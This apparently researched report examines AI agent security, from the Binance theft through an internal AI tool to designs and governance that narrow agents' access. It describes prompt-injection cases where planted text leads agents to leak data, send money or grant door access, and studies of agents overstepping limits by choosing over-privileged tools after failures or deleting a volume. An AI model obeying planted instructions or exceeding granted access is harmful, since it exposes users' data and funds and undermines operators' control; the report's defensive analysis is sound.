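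Segal is right about those steps, all of which predate today's AI. Even the step on 20 October may not have required a model. Companies have long used remote administration software to install updates and run commands on employees' computers. If Binance's AI tool could do the same, an ordinary administration tool with the same permissions would probably have worked just as well for the thieves, and they would not have had to get a model to follow their instructions.

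An AI tool could have given the attackers additional help in two ways. They could have asked it in plain language who could deploy software to the wallet systems, although they had already learned about the wallet team in June. They could also have planted instructions in shared material for A's and C's own assistants to follow, a method that would not have worked on ordinary software. Binance has published no evidence of either.

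The more important difference may be who gets such tools. A company normally restricts remote administration software to a small IT group because everyone understands that it controls other people's machines. A coding assistant looks like a personal aid, so a company may give it to every engineer without noticing that it has similar powers. At Binance, the assistant was available on the computer of an engineer who apparently did not work on wallets. If its permissions were as broad as Yi He suggests, the AI label mattered mainly because it made those permissions easier to grant.

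The Binance theft was the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with AI tools that a company builds or runs for itself. Segal also calls it the first to raise that question about a company's AI tools in general, but the Drift theft of August 2025 had already done so for tools that suppliers run.

### Repairs and recovery

Binance has rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls, and replaced the affected computers. It has withdrawn the engineers' credentials and tokens, tightened controls on employees' devices and added checks to its wallet services. Rebuilding the access controls suggests that Binance found them inadequate, but it has not published the new permissions, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool now has less access than before. Binance said on 3 November that it had closed the entry points it had identified. The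 final cause was still unknown almost four weeks later, so there may be entry points it has not found.

Preventing one engineer's AI tool session from affecting another engineer's computer would have blocked the route the thieves took on 20 October, but engineers would have needed another way to fix problems on a colleague's machine. Shorter-lived deployment tokens would have helped less, because the thieves controlled A's computer and could have waited for the next token.

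A limit on how much the signing service could pay out would have capped the loss however the attackers got in. With a limit of $50 million an hour, for example, they could have taken less than $200 million in the time they had, provided the limit covered every kind of transfer and they could not change it. The limit would also have delayed customers' large withdrawals, which an exchange that competes on speed has reason to avoid.

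Segal advises running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. He says this "removes the entire attack". It would have stopped the attack made through the interview, but the engineer would have taken the precaution only if he distrusted a prospective employer or was already in the habit. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra wants tighter control over what employees can download and run, though he told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work.

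Binance promised to cover customers' losses from its emergency fund and its own money. By 3 November, it and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, roughly 45% of what the thieves took. The day after the theft, Binance had estimated that amount at $3 billion. Makhana Mornings points out that the figure depends on market prices and that the frozen assets have not yet been returned. InternetUA reports that the US Justice Department has since sued for the forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency. Analysts estimate that over $600 million of the stolen money has passed through THORChain, a service that exchanges cryptocurrencies without identifying its users.

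After the theft, Binance also tested its staff with simulated phishing and other deceptions. Seven employees failed, and each received a serious warning that another failure could lead to dismissal. Such warnings may make people more careful, but they could also make them slower to report a real mistake. Segal notes that an employee who suspects an interview was a sham already has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to having looked for another job on a company laptop. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward. An early report could have helped Binance, because at least about four weeks passed between the sham interview in September and the theft, but Segal says he has no information on whether Engineer B suspected anything.

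## Technical ways to narrow an agent's access

A company can give an agent more power than a task needs and trust it to use only what the task requires. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* by giving 11 models 544 invented tasks. Six of the models chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks.

Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were standard, and three had wider powers or skipped safeguards. In a task to change an employee's manager, for example, the standard tools went through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The others wrote directly to the employee database or used master credentials to update every company directory. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that the standard tools were sufficient.

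The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, such as a maintenance outage, and the agent had five turns. The researchers counted a violation when the agent used a powerful tool before trying every standard one. The violation rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Tool failures caused much of the overreach. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five tasks, but chose one in 13 after one standard tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. The PocketOS agent also deleted a volume after a credential problem had interrupted its work. A trial in which every tool works may therefore understate how often an agent overreaches.

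Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce overreach. It taught two small models to refuse most harmful requests, but one model's overreach rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% of tasks, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at overreach worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a simpler remedy on eight models. They added a note to each tool's description giving its level of power and a cost from 1 to 10. This cut Qwen3.5-397B's violation rate from 38.4% to 19.1%. But in many cases the agent tried each of the three standard tools only once before using a powerful one, although a second attempt at any of them would have succeeded. When the researchers also told the model to prefer low privilege and retry, it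 completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. It still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks.

A restrained agent can also leave work undone. In this experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a violation rate of only 1.5%, but it completed just 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Someone else then has to do the work, but for a company this is much better than a misused master credential.

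These rates show that an agent's tendency to overreach varies with the model, the wording of its instructions and whether something has just gone wrong. If a task never requires master credentials, removing them protects the company in all of these conditions. The rates don't predict how often office agents overreach, because every simulated task offered three chances to use access it didn't need.

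### Five levels, applied to one request

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a system can narrow access. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "send Dana my free times next week".

| Level | Limit for this request | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent sees | Calendar lookup, company directory, sending a message | Opening files or deleting events |
| Whether it may use a tool at this step | It may send once, after the calendar lookup | Further messages |
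| Which arguments the tool accepts | Next week's dates; Dana's address from the directory; no other recipients | Sending the times to a stranger |
| How much data comes back | Free and busy times only | Disclosing what the meetings are about |
| What a sub-agent receives | The list of free times and permission to send it to Dana | A helper agent reading the calendar for itself |

The tools an agent can see pose a risk even if it has no reason to use most of them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) points out that a planted instruction, an invented plan or a single mistake can trigger any high-risk tool visible to the agent.

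The levels also back each other up. Suppose an outsider's invitation contains an instruction to send the user's diary to another address. A lookup that returns only free and busy times keeps the instruction from reaching the model. If the instruction gets through anyway, the limit on recipients stops the message.

Limits on data are hard to set when an agent makes many small requests. One week of a person's free times reveals little, but a year of them could show when that person regularly leaves early for medical treatment. Surapani and colleagues name limiting this accumulation as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

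No administrator could write such limits by hand for every request. The main technical designs differ in who or what writes the limits, and none prevents all harm.

### Filtering the tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes software that changes which tools are available to an agent as it works. The software first examines the agent's code and runs the agent to find out which tools it actually has. A model then labels each tool low-risk if it only reads data and high-risk if it changes something. The company can replace these labels with its own.

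A filter checks which tools the agent proposes to use next. If they are all low-risk, the agent keeps access to every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it gets only the ones it proposed. If it proposes both kinds, the high-risk ones have to wait for a later step. A second model, the judge, must also approve each high-risk call. The judge sees only a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning. In the request about Dana, the assistant could look up the calendar immediately, but the judge would have to approve the message.

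The filter is ordinary code and works the same way every time, but the judge can make mistakes. The judge relies on a summary based partly on what the tools returned, so a stranger's text might influence its decisions.

A more basic weakness is that read-only tools can also leak data. In one test, the agent followed planted instructions to visit a website in about half of the attempts, because AgenTRIM treated visiting a page as low-risk. An attacker could use such a visit to steal data. A company can label web access high-risk, but when Betser and colleagues labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks.

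### Taking permission from the request itself

An OAuth scope can let an agent make bank transfers, but it cannot express a specific instruction such as "transfer $100 to Bob". *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer scopes will not fix this, because the right amount may depend on information the agent has not yet looked up. The paper's system, PAuth, uses the user's request as the permission.

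Their example is a user who wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles it as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the request, so that the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. A model at each bank translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then works out from the program which calls the bank should expect.
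3. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure.
4. Chase checks Citi's signature, calculates $1,200 ÷ 4 = $300, and accepts a transfer of exactly $300 to the Citi account.

If the agent tries to send $301, or $300 to somebody else, Chase asks the user. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the agent, because Chase never relies on the agent's account of what it is doing.

The user's request therefore serves as the policy, and the services enforce it. PAuth cannot protect a user who signs a request without reading it. A bank's model could also mistranslate the request, though this would usually lead only to an unnecessary question, since the bank accepts only what the program allows. Every service involved must see the text of the request, so a mail provider might learn why the user wants to meet Dana. Either the services have to install PAuth, or the company has to run a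 go-between that holds the OAuth tokens for them and would be an attractive target for thieves.

PAuth works best with amounts, dates and account numbers. It could check that the message goes to Dana's address, but a model would probably write the list of free times. PAuth treats text from a model as unpredictable, so it would ask the user to approve the message.

Progent, a 2025 design, checks each tool call against written rules. Administrators typically write such rules in advance. For example, a rule might forbid agents to email outside addresses without a manager's approval. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Progent can narrow an agent's permissions automatically during a task but needs approval to widen them. Software outside the model enforces the rules, so the model cannot bypass them even if planted text misleads it. But general rules can still permit actions the user never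 wanted. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a $500 spending limit, which would let an agent pay $499 when the user had asked it to pay $100.

### Following where information came from

Other designs limit what an agent may do next based on what it has already read. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, SEAgent, in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy determines where information may go. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or runs something, how sensitive that is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. SEAgent records each exchange between users, agents, tools and databases as a link in a graph, then checks the path against its rules before allowing a tool call.

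One of its rules stops an agent from making any sensitive change once it has read unchecked outside content. Another stops an agent from sending email once it has read highly sensitive personal data. If a company labeled its calendar as highly sensitive personal data, the assistant could not email Dana the free times, but it could if the label were milder.

Ji and colleagues recommend that developers or service providers write the labels, because they know what each tool does. In their experiments, a model proposed the labels and people corrected them. Wrong labels can cause SEAgent to block legitimate actions or allow harmful ones. In one case, SEAgent stopped an agent from recording health data for its user because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled "unchecked".

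SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches. This reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default, so SEAgent cannot stop an attack its policy writers did not foresee. Its rules apply only to tool calls, so they would have missed EchoLeak, in which data left through an image in Copilot's answer.

In CaMeL, another 2025 design, the model that makes the plan receives only the user's request, so a stranger's email cannot add a step. A second model reads emails and documents but cannot call tools. The first model writes the plan as a program, which, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain, other software can analyse to see whether it matches what the user wanted. Rules written in advance also limit how data from untrusted sources may reach sensitive actions.

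Text added by an attacker can still change the data that a step uses. Ji and colleagues showed this in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message, but an attacker had added text to the message giving a different ID. CaMeL followed the right plan, reading the message and granting access, but gave the attacker access. A rule against using IDs found in messages would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the owner's request. The request about Dana carries the same risk if the assistant takes her address from a recent email instead of the company directory.

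### Access that costs something and expires

In the GitHub example, a token limited to what one task needed didn't give the agent enough access for the next. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with little access and temporarily gets more as it needs it. The agent's owner sets the starting access and an outer limit, and the company's security team decides which combinations of access no agent may ever hold. The software that issues credentials enforces these rules and revokes temporary access when it expires.

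Borrowed access also uses up a budget. In the researchers' example, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. The ceiling forbids any session from combining untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. As a session approaches that combination, the weights are multiplied by

s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the three elements already present. One element gives a multiplier of 1.5 and two give 3. The issuer refuses the third at any price.

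Suppose an agent that has read public comments, which are untrusted content, has to repair a program in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a second element, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, or 240 for 20 minutes. In the researchers' example, another agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six, and then gives up both permissions. It uses 93 units, including a small number added for repeated requests.

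In a second illustration, planted text leads the agent to request one private repository after another in order to publish them. It gets eight of the owner's 48 before its remaining budget is too small for the next. The ceiling prevents the leak by blocking both of the agent's attempts to publish, while the budget only limits how much the agent can read.

The ceiling would also interfere with office work. The restriction lasts for the whole session, because giving back access does not erase what the agent has read. An assistant that had read a stranger's email and the user's private calendar could not send Dana anything unless the owner made an exception. The issuer also can't control credentials it did not issue, such as a password the agent finds in a file.

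Parkinson and colleagues used simulations for both illustrations and have not built the system. Their later experiment with labelled tools tested one part of the idea, that agents will economise if they can see the price. The labels often only delayed the use of a powerful tool, so the enforced limits probably matter more than the prices.

### What the tests measured

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It covers office work, Slack, banking and travel. In the version Betser and colleagues used, the agent has 97 ordinary tasks with simulated tools and data. In another 629 test cases, an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent will read. In one banking case, a file contains instructions to send money to the attacker. The benchmark measures how often the attacker succeeds and how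 often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack.

In the table, figures in brackets are for the same agent without the protection.

| Design | Test, year and model | Successful attacks | Work completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo, 2026, GPT-4o | 2.3% (24.3%) | 77.1% without an attack (71.1%); 69.2% under attack (60.4%) | About 1.85 times the time and twice the money |
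| PAuth | AuthBench, 2026, mainly GPT-4.1 | None of 634 improper calls went through without a question to the user | 100 of 100 reworded tasks without a question; 71 of 100 in the original wording | $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for work, 2026 | 0% (39.1%) | 68.3% correct tool calls (73.0%) | About a third more text to process; 1.6 to 3.2 times the time |
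| Progent | AgentDojo, 2025, as Betser and colleagues report it | Fewer than without it (39.9%) | Clearly less than without it (79%) | No comparable figure |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, 2025, as Betser and colleagues report it; not a GPT model | Low | Very low | Roughly 3 to 9 times the time, a range that also covers another design |
| Elastic least privilege | Not tested | – | – | – |

These results do not show which design is best, because attack success rates varied widely even without protection. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded in 17% of cases in one team's tests and 51% in another's, so the second team's design had more attacks to prevent.

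The tests also measured different things. Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench from AgentDojo's tasks and added a set of shopping tasks. They sent the services improper calls, such as a payment with a changed amount, and checked whether PAuth detected them. They did not try to trick a model with planted text. This is a good test of the checking software, which has to work even if an attacker controls the agent, but it shows little about how often an attack would cause an agent to make such calls.

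SEAgent's two main results come from different benchmarks, so they do not show how many AgentDojo tasks it can complete while blocking every attack there. Its overhead also depends on its memory component, which selects what the agent may recall from earlier exchanges. The figures in the table are for tests with that component. Without it, SEAgent took about as long as the unprotected agent.

AgenTRIM's remaining failures came mainly from one attack, an instruction to visit a website. It appeared in all 21 Slack tasks and succeeded in about half of them, accounting for roughly 10 of the 14 or so successful attacks across the benchmark. A company that lets its assistant browse the web should therefore give that weakness more weight than it has in the 2.3% average. Surprisingly, the protected agent also completed more tasks than the unprotected one. Betser and colleagues noticed that agents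 often call the same tool repeatedly, and AgenTRIM's progress summaries, which prompt them to move on, may explain the improvement.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest models resist planted instructions far better, so the percentages probably overstate how often attacks on unprotected agents would succeed today. The limits that ordinary software enforces would work the same way with a newer model.

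### Approval prompts

Several of these designs prompt the user for a decision when they cannot make one automatically. The 93% approval rate reported for one coding agent does not separate safe requests from harmful ones. To judge approval prompts as a safeguard, a company needs to know how often people approve harmful requests, which Parkinson and colleagues list among the questions that user studies still have to answer.

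Part of the problem with asking users to approve each tool call is the number of prompts. Of AuthBench's 100 tasks, 44 need at least three calls, and 26 of those need at least five. If every other task needs at least one, the total is at least 240 calls. A person who gave an assistant ten such tasks a day would see at least 24 prompts a day on average. Many would ask about intermediate results, such as an account balance, that the user never mentioned and may not know how to check. Sharma and colleagues expect such users to switch on automatic approval.

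PAuth reduces the number of approval prompts by asking the user only about calls that don't follow from the user's request, and it shows the exact amount and recipient. SEAgent can show the path the information took and lets the user choose "always allow this pattern". That choice saves the user work, but it creates a permanent exception that a later attack could use.

Grouping requests can make an attack easier to spot. In the example of the agent that collects private repositories, the owner sees one request for 22 repositories during a task meant only to summarise comments. The owner might have approved several separate requests before noticing anything odd. Parkinson and colleagues add that the software issuing the credentials should write the explanation from its own records, because planted text may control the reasons the agent gives.

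Approval prompts make the most sense for rare actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a confidential file outside the company. For actions that can wait, a delay like the one Railway now applies to deletions protects even users who approve every prompt.

### Isolated workspaces

An isolated workspace, or sandbox, lets an agent run commands and change files without direct access to the rest of the computer or the company's live systems. According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), a sandbox limits damage and keeps live systems and their credentials out of reach, but it can block legitimate work and cannot prevent prompt injection by itself.

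How much a sandbox protects depends on what the company puts in it. At PocketOS, the agent found the Railway token in a file. A sandbox with a copy of every project file would have included the token too. To keep the agent from using it, the company would also have had to leave that file out or block connections to Railway. Blocking connections can also stop coding agents from downloading software packages, which they often need to do.

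Isolation suits coding better than office work. A coding agent can do most of its job on a copy of the code and submit the result for review. An assistant that emails someone the user's free times needs access to the real calendar and mail system, and an attacker who misleads the assistant can misuse that access. Isolation would still keep the assistant away from the other files on the user's computer.

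Designers can also isolate tools from one another. IsolateGPT gives each tool its own model in a separate compartment, while a central model plans the work and assigns it. In Ji and colleagues' tests, this cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.1% to 0.8%. But on API-Bank tasks that needed two tools, 37% of its tool calls were correct, compared with 79% for the unprotected agent. The average task took 34 seconds instead of 10, and IsolateGPT wrongly treated 18% of these harmless tasks as attacks. It also did little to protect the central model. When the researchers planted instructions in a document database that this model read, between 43% and 55% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm.

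### Vague requests and agents that use a screen

All of these designs work better when the request is precise. One of the original AgentDojo tasks asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and "add her to the necessary channels", with the details in a message from Bob to Alice. Software can't determine from that request alone which channels are necessary. PAuth needed clarification from the user on 29 of the 100 tasks in their original wording because they were vague or referred to information stored elsewhere. After the researchers rewrote them to include the missing details, such as the colleague's address and the names of two channels in the Slack task, PAuth needed no further clarification.

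The request "Send Dana my free times next week" has similar gaps. The user may know two Danas, and the request leaves unclear whether lunch counts as free and whether to use mail or chat. The assistant could look for the answers in old messages, but then it would need access to the mailbox, and a stranger's email could influence its decisions. Surapani and colleagues point out that having a model write the permissions is circular, because the permissions exist to restrain a model that cannot be fully trusted.

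As a practical compromise, the agent can restate the request before it starts: "Email Dana Ruiz at her company address with the gaps of at least 30 minutes between 9 and 5, Monday to Friday." The user then checks one sentence instead of several technical prompts. The PAuth paper suggests highlighting the details the agent has filled in, which matters because an attacker may have supplied one of them. The user still has to notice a wrong address, but it appears in a sentence they have a reason to read.

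Agents that operate a screen are harder to restrict than agents that call tools. When an agent sends mail through a connector, it calls a tool named "send message", and software can check the recipient. An agent using a browser clicks on the screen instead. The same click may send a message, delete it or close a window, depending on what is on the screen, so a rule about clicks would be useless. Limiting what the agent sees is also difficult. If it opens a webmail page to write to a colleague, it also sees the latest subject lines in the inbox, including any from strangers.

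Christodorescu and colleagues describe one way around the first problem, a system called ceLLMate. It ignores the clicks and checks the requests that the browser sends to the website, where sending and deleting look different. Its rules depend on information from the website's developers, so a company cannot apply it to every site its staff use. Working out the right rules automatically from a user's request is still unsolved.

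## How organisations grant, review and withdraw access

Technical limits work only if someone decides what an agent is for, checks that the decision still fits, and removes the agent's access when the job ends. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes a common failure in which a team gives a new agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the first job involves only reading. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team grants more access than the repairs need and never reviews it.

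### From request to retirement

If a company's credit department wants an agent to find overdue invoices and draft reminders to customers, Microsoft's guidance says the agent needs a named owner and a written statement of what it may do and why. The owner might be the credit manager, who would approve changes to the agent's access and help respond if something went wrong. A reviewer could check requests against a statement such as "find invoices more than 30 days overdue and draft reminders", which wouldn't justify access to personnel files.

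The agent then gets its own account. If five agents share one key, investigators can't tell them apart in the logs, and cancelling the key to stop one agent stops all five. An agent with its own account can still act for a particular employee, as long as the system records both. Microsoft says teams often don't decide whether an agent acts as itself, as a user or as a mix of the two, and discover the omission during an investigation, when nobody can establish who authorised an action.

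Microsoft advises building roles around small tasks instead of departments. For example, a credit clerk may be able to issue refunds and change customers' bank details, but the agent needs only to read invoices and create drafts. Each role should also specify which sites or workspaces and which data it covers, and whether the agent may read, write, export or administer. The services the agent calls should check these limits on every request, because the limits are easiest to bypass at a service that relies on an earlier check.

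When a reminder bounces because a customer's address is out of date, just-in-time access lets the agent edit that customer's record for one correction. The extra permission then expires automatically, while the agent's account stays the same. If the agent makes four such corrections a week and each takes five minutes, it can edit customer records for 20 of the week's 10,080 minutes, or about 0.2% of the time. Someone who stole the agent's token would therefore have little time in which to edit records. Planted text could still lead the agent to request the permission, so a person or a rule has to check the reason. Microsoft recommends extra approval for deleting data, exporting it or changing permissions.

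The log should let an investigator reconstruct the correction later. Microsoft lists the fields a log needs, which in this case might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice reminder agent |
| On behalf of | The clerk who asked for the correction |
| Role and scope | Edit contact details, one customer |
| Resource and action | Customer 4417, email address changed |
| Time | 3 March, 14:05 |
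| Correlation ID | A number shared by every step of the job |

A correlation ID connects a clerk's request to the agent's tool call and the resulting change in the customer database. A log of only the model's replies is not enough for an investigation, because it leaves out the agent's permissions and tool calls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also advise against giving agents write access to logs. In their example of an update agent, this restriction would have protected the firewall records.

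Reviews should happen regularly and whenever the job changes. The same agencies use a hypothetical example to show the danger of checking permissions only once. In it, a purchasing agent can reach a company's financial systems, mail and contracts, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account. The agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents, comparing it periodically with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any unregistered ones.

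When a department stops using an agent, someone has to close its account and cancel its tokens and keys. Microsoft tells companies to test this process as they would any other feature, and to practise reversing the agent's actions, such as a batch of unintended changes. A drill can reveal that switching the agent off blocks new sessions but leaves an existing access token working for up to an hour. It is therefore useful to measure how long it takes until every service refuses the agent's requests.

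Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it gains if companies follow its advice, but most of the steps are long-established practice for employees' accounts. Following all of them is a lot of work for an agent that drafts reminders. A small company could begin by recording the agent's owner and purpose and testing a way to switch it off.

### Permissions that are harmless only separately

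An agent may have access to mail, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, and each connection may look low-risk when reviewed separately. Microsoft warns that the combination lets the agent link data across the systems and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. The company recommends tools that analyse an agent's permissions together.

Reviewing each system separately misses the risks that come from combining them. Four systems require four approvals, but there are 11 ways to combine two or more of them (2⁴ − 4 − 1). With ten systems there are 1,013. No committee can examine them all, and most are harmless. A reviewer can find many of the dangerous ones by checking whether the agent would have private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, which together are Willison's condition for data theft. Destructive combinations, such as permission to delete both a database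 and its backups, need a separate check.

The credit department's agent could come to meet Willison's condition after two small changes. At first it reads invoices and writes drafts that a clerk sends. If the department then lets it read customers' replies, strangers can send it instructions. If it can also send mail itself, it can pass customers' financial details to them. Each change seems like a minor convenience, and a different person might approve each one.

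### Connections that nobody approved

Many agents never go through such a process. An employee can connect an outside assistant to a work account in about a minute by signing in and accepting a consent screen, as a Vercel employee did with Context.ai. The agent then has no named owner in the company, and people may forget to cancel its access token when the employee stops using it.

A company's consent settings determine whether an employee can approve an outside application's access. In Microsoft 365, administrators can forbid employees to approve outside applications, let them approve only certain permissions for applications from verified publishers, or let Microsoft set the rules. In the summer of 2025 Microsoft began tightening the rules it manages, requiring an administrator's approval before an outside application can access employees' files and SharePoint sites. Later that year it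 announced the same restriction for mail, calendars and Teams content. Companies that had already chosen their own rules kept them. Administrators can also approve an application for the whole company, so a hasty approval by an administrator may expose more accounts than one by an employee.

Google Workspace had a looser default as of late 2025, letting adult users connect any outside application that an administrator had not specifically restricted. Administrators could instead block all such applications or allow only those that requested basic sign-in details. They could also make exceptions for applications they trusted.

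Stricter consent settings do not cover every way an agent can get access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in August 2026 that people commonly give agents their own work passwords. NIST's *Back to the Future* also describes agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account, where they can impersonate the employee and use everything the account can reach. Neither arrangement needs a consent screen. A company that blocks OAuth connections without offering an alternative may therefore end up worse off, because a password usually gives access to much more than a token with limited scopes.

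### What surveys find

Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool on Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing first. The survey also found that 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access.

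Even if Syskit had picked its respondents at random, a sample of that size would give the 43% a margin of error of about five points. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as thorough. Some companies with a partial review may have checked only the sites they opened to Copilot, which would be a sensible way to start.

In the survey, 83% of respondents said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any given moment, but only 4% could have given an outside auditor a complete report within an hour, and 55% would have needed a day or longer. Someone who needs a day to assemble the list probably does not know it "at any given moment". Nine percent of respondents let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it. This can be riskier than Copilot's approach, which uses the permissions of the person asking, because a junior employee who uses a director's agent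 might get answers from the director's files.

JumpCloud, which sells software for managing identities and devices, reports that 66% of organisations give agents at least as much access as their human users have, and that 38% give agents significantly more in business-critical systems (Sanjana Y, 2026). *Calculating How Much Access Your AI Agents Actually Have*, by a marketing writer at the company, does not state how many organisations took part or how JumpCloud chose them.

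The 66% also combines agents that have the same access as their users with agents that have more. Equal access can be a deliberate result of delegation, and may be acceptable if the user's own permissions are sound. An agent with more access than any of its users can become a confused deputy, so the 38% is more worrying. JumpCloud also found that human approval of high-risk actions fell from 48% during testing to 29% in important live systems. Approval may be less common where it matters more, although some companies could have replaced it with tighter permissions after testing.

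The most nearly independent figures come from a September 2026 survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers by Clutch, a directory of business service firms. Clutch does not sell access controls, but it lists companies that build AI systems. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents had tried to build an agent, 95% of those had succeeded, and 91% of the successful builders said their agents could reach company data. Together, these figures mean that about 55% of all the workers surveyed had built an agent with access to company data. This seems too high for the workforce as a whole, and the survey may have attracted people who already liked AI.

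Tilo's findings about mistakes are still useful because they come from people who use the agents, not from managers. Some 49% reported that an agent had sent something it shouldn't have, and 42% that one had deleted or modified something it shouldn't have. Tilo doesn't break these down by severity, so a clumsy email and a leaked customer list may count the same. Employers had also encouraged 71% of the employees to build agents, so much of the access that nobody reviewed may come from people doing what their managers asked.

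### Official advice

NIST published a draft concept paper in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment, how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined answer. These questions remain largely unsettled in the field.

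The proposed project covers office assistants, security agents and software development inside organisations. It excludes both external agents from untrusted sources and systems that only retrieve documents for a model to use in an answer, so much of the oversharing problem with Copilot falls outside it. NIST plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk on NIST's next steps that Galluzzo was due to give on 10 November.

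NIST takes firmer positions in the August post. It wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system operating them. It warns against permanent keys, and against asking people for approval so often that they click "allow" by reflex. It also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires an application to prove with each request that it holds a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This would help less against an intruder who controls a supplier's servers and can copy the key too.

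In September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens. The guidelines recommend how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, as Jadhav reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026).

The six national cybersecurity agencies go further than NIST by advising companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks. They also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages and reducing it after failures. They say an agent should never be able to change its own privileges, and any authority it passes to another agent should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. In a passage that TinyFish quotes, the agencies tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature.

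None of this advice is legally binding on private companies, though a customer may write parts of it into a contract.

### What data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an agent reads messages containing personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for the processing. Employees' consent is usually a poor basis, because people can't easily refuse an employer they depend on for wages. Companies often rely instead on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the interests of the people whose data is processed. Processing messages about health or trade union membership requires an additional justification.

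A company generally has to tell people how it uses their data, but it doesn't need the agreement of every client and colleague who writes to an employee before an assistant summarises their mail. It also can't freely reuse messages for a new purpose. If a client sends a complaint expecting someone to handle it, and an agent later searches the same correspondence to rate employees' performance, the company has to show that the new use is compatible with the original one or find a separate basis for it. It must also assess the risks in advance if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to the people affected.

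The regulation contains its own version of least privilege. By default, a company may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose, and this limit covers who can access the data as well as how much the company collects. A company would find it hard to defend giving a mail assistant that serves only one team access to every employee's inbox. The law requires security "appropriate" to the risk, taking account of the state of the art, but does not prescribe named owners, just-in-time access or a particular log format. A regulator could therefore treat the agencies' advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

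Unapproved connections create a separate legal problem. When a supplier processes personal data on a company's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract that restricts what the supplier does with the data. An employee who accepts a consumer product's terms has probably not put such a contract in place for the company, so the company can be in breach even if nobody steals the supplier's token.

### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

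On 10 October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued on X that companies should assume any advanced model they deploy could be compromised. His reason, as Constantin explains in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026), was that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, not that models are malicious. Companies already manage powerful employees by establishing who they are, limiting their privileges, logging their activity and containing the damage they could do.

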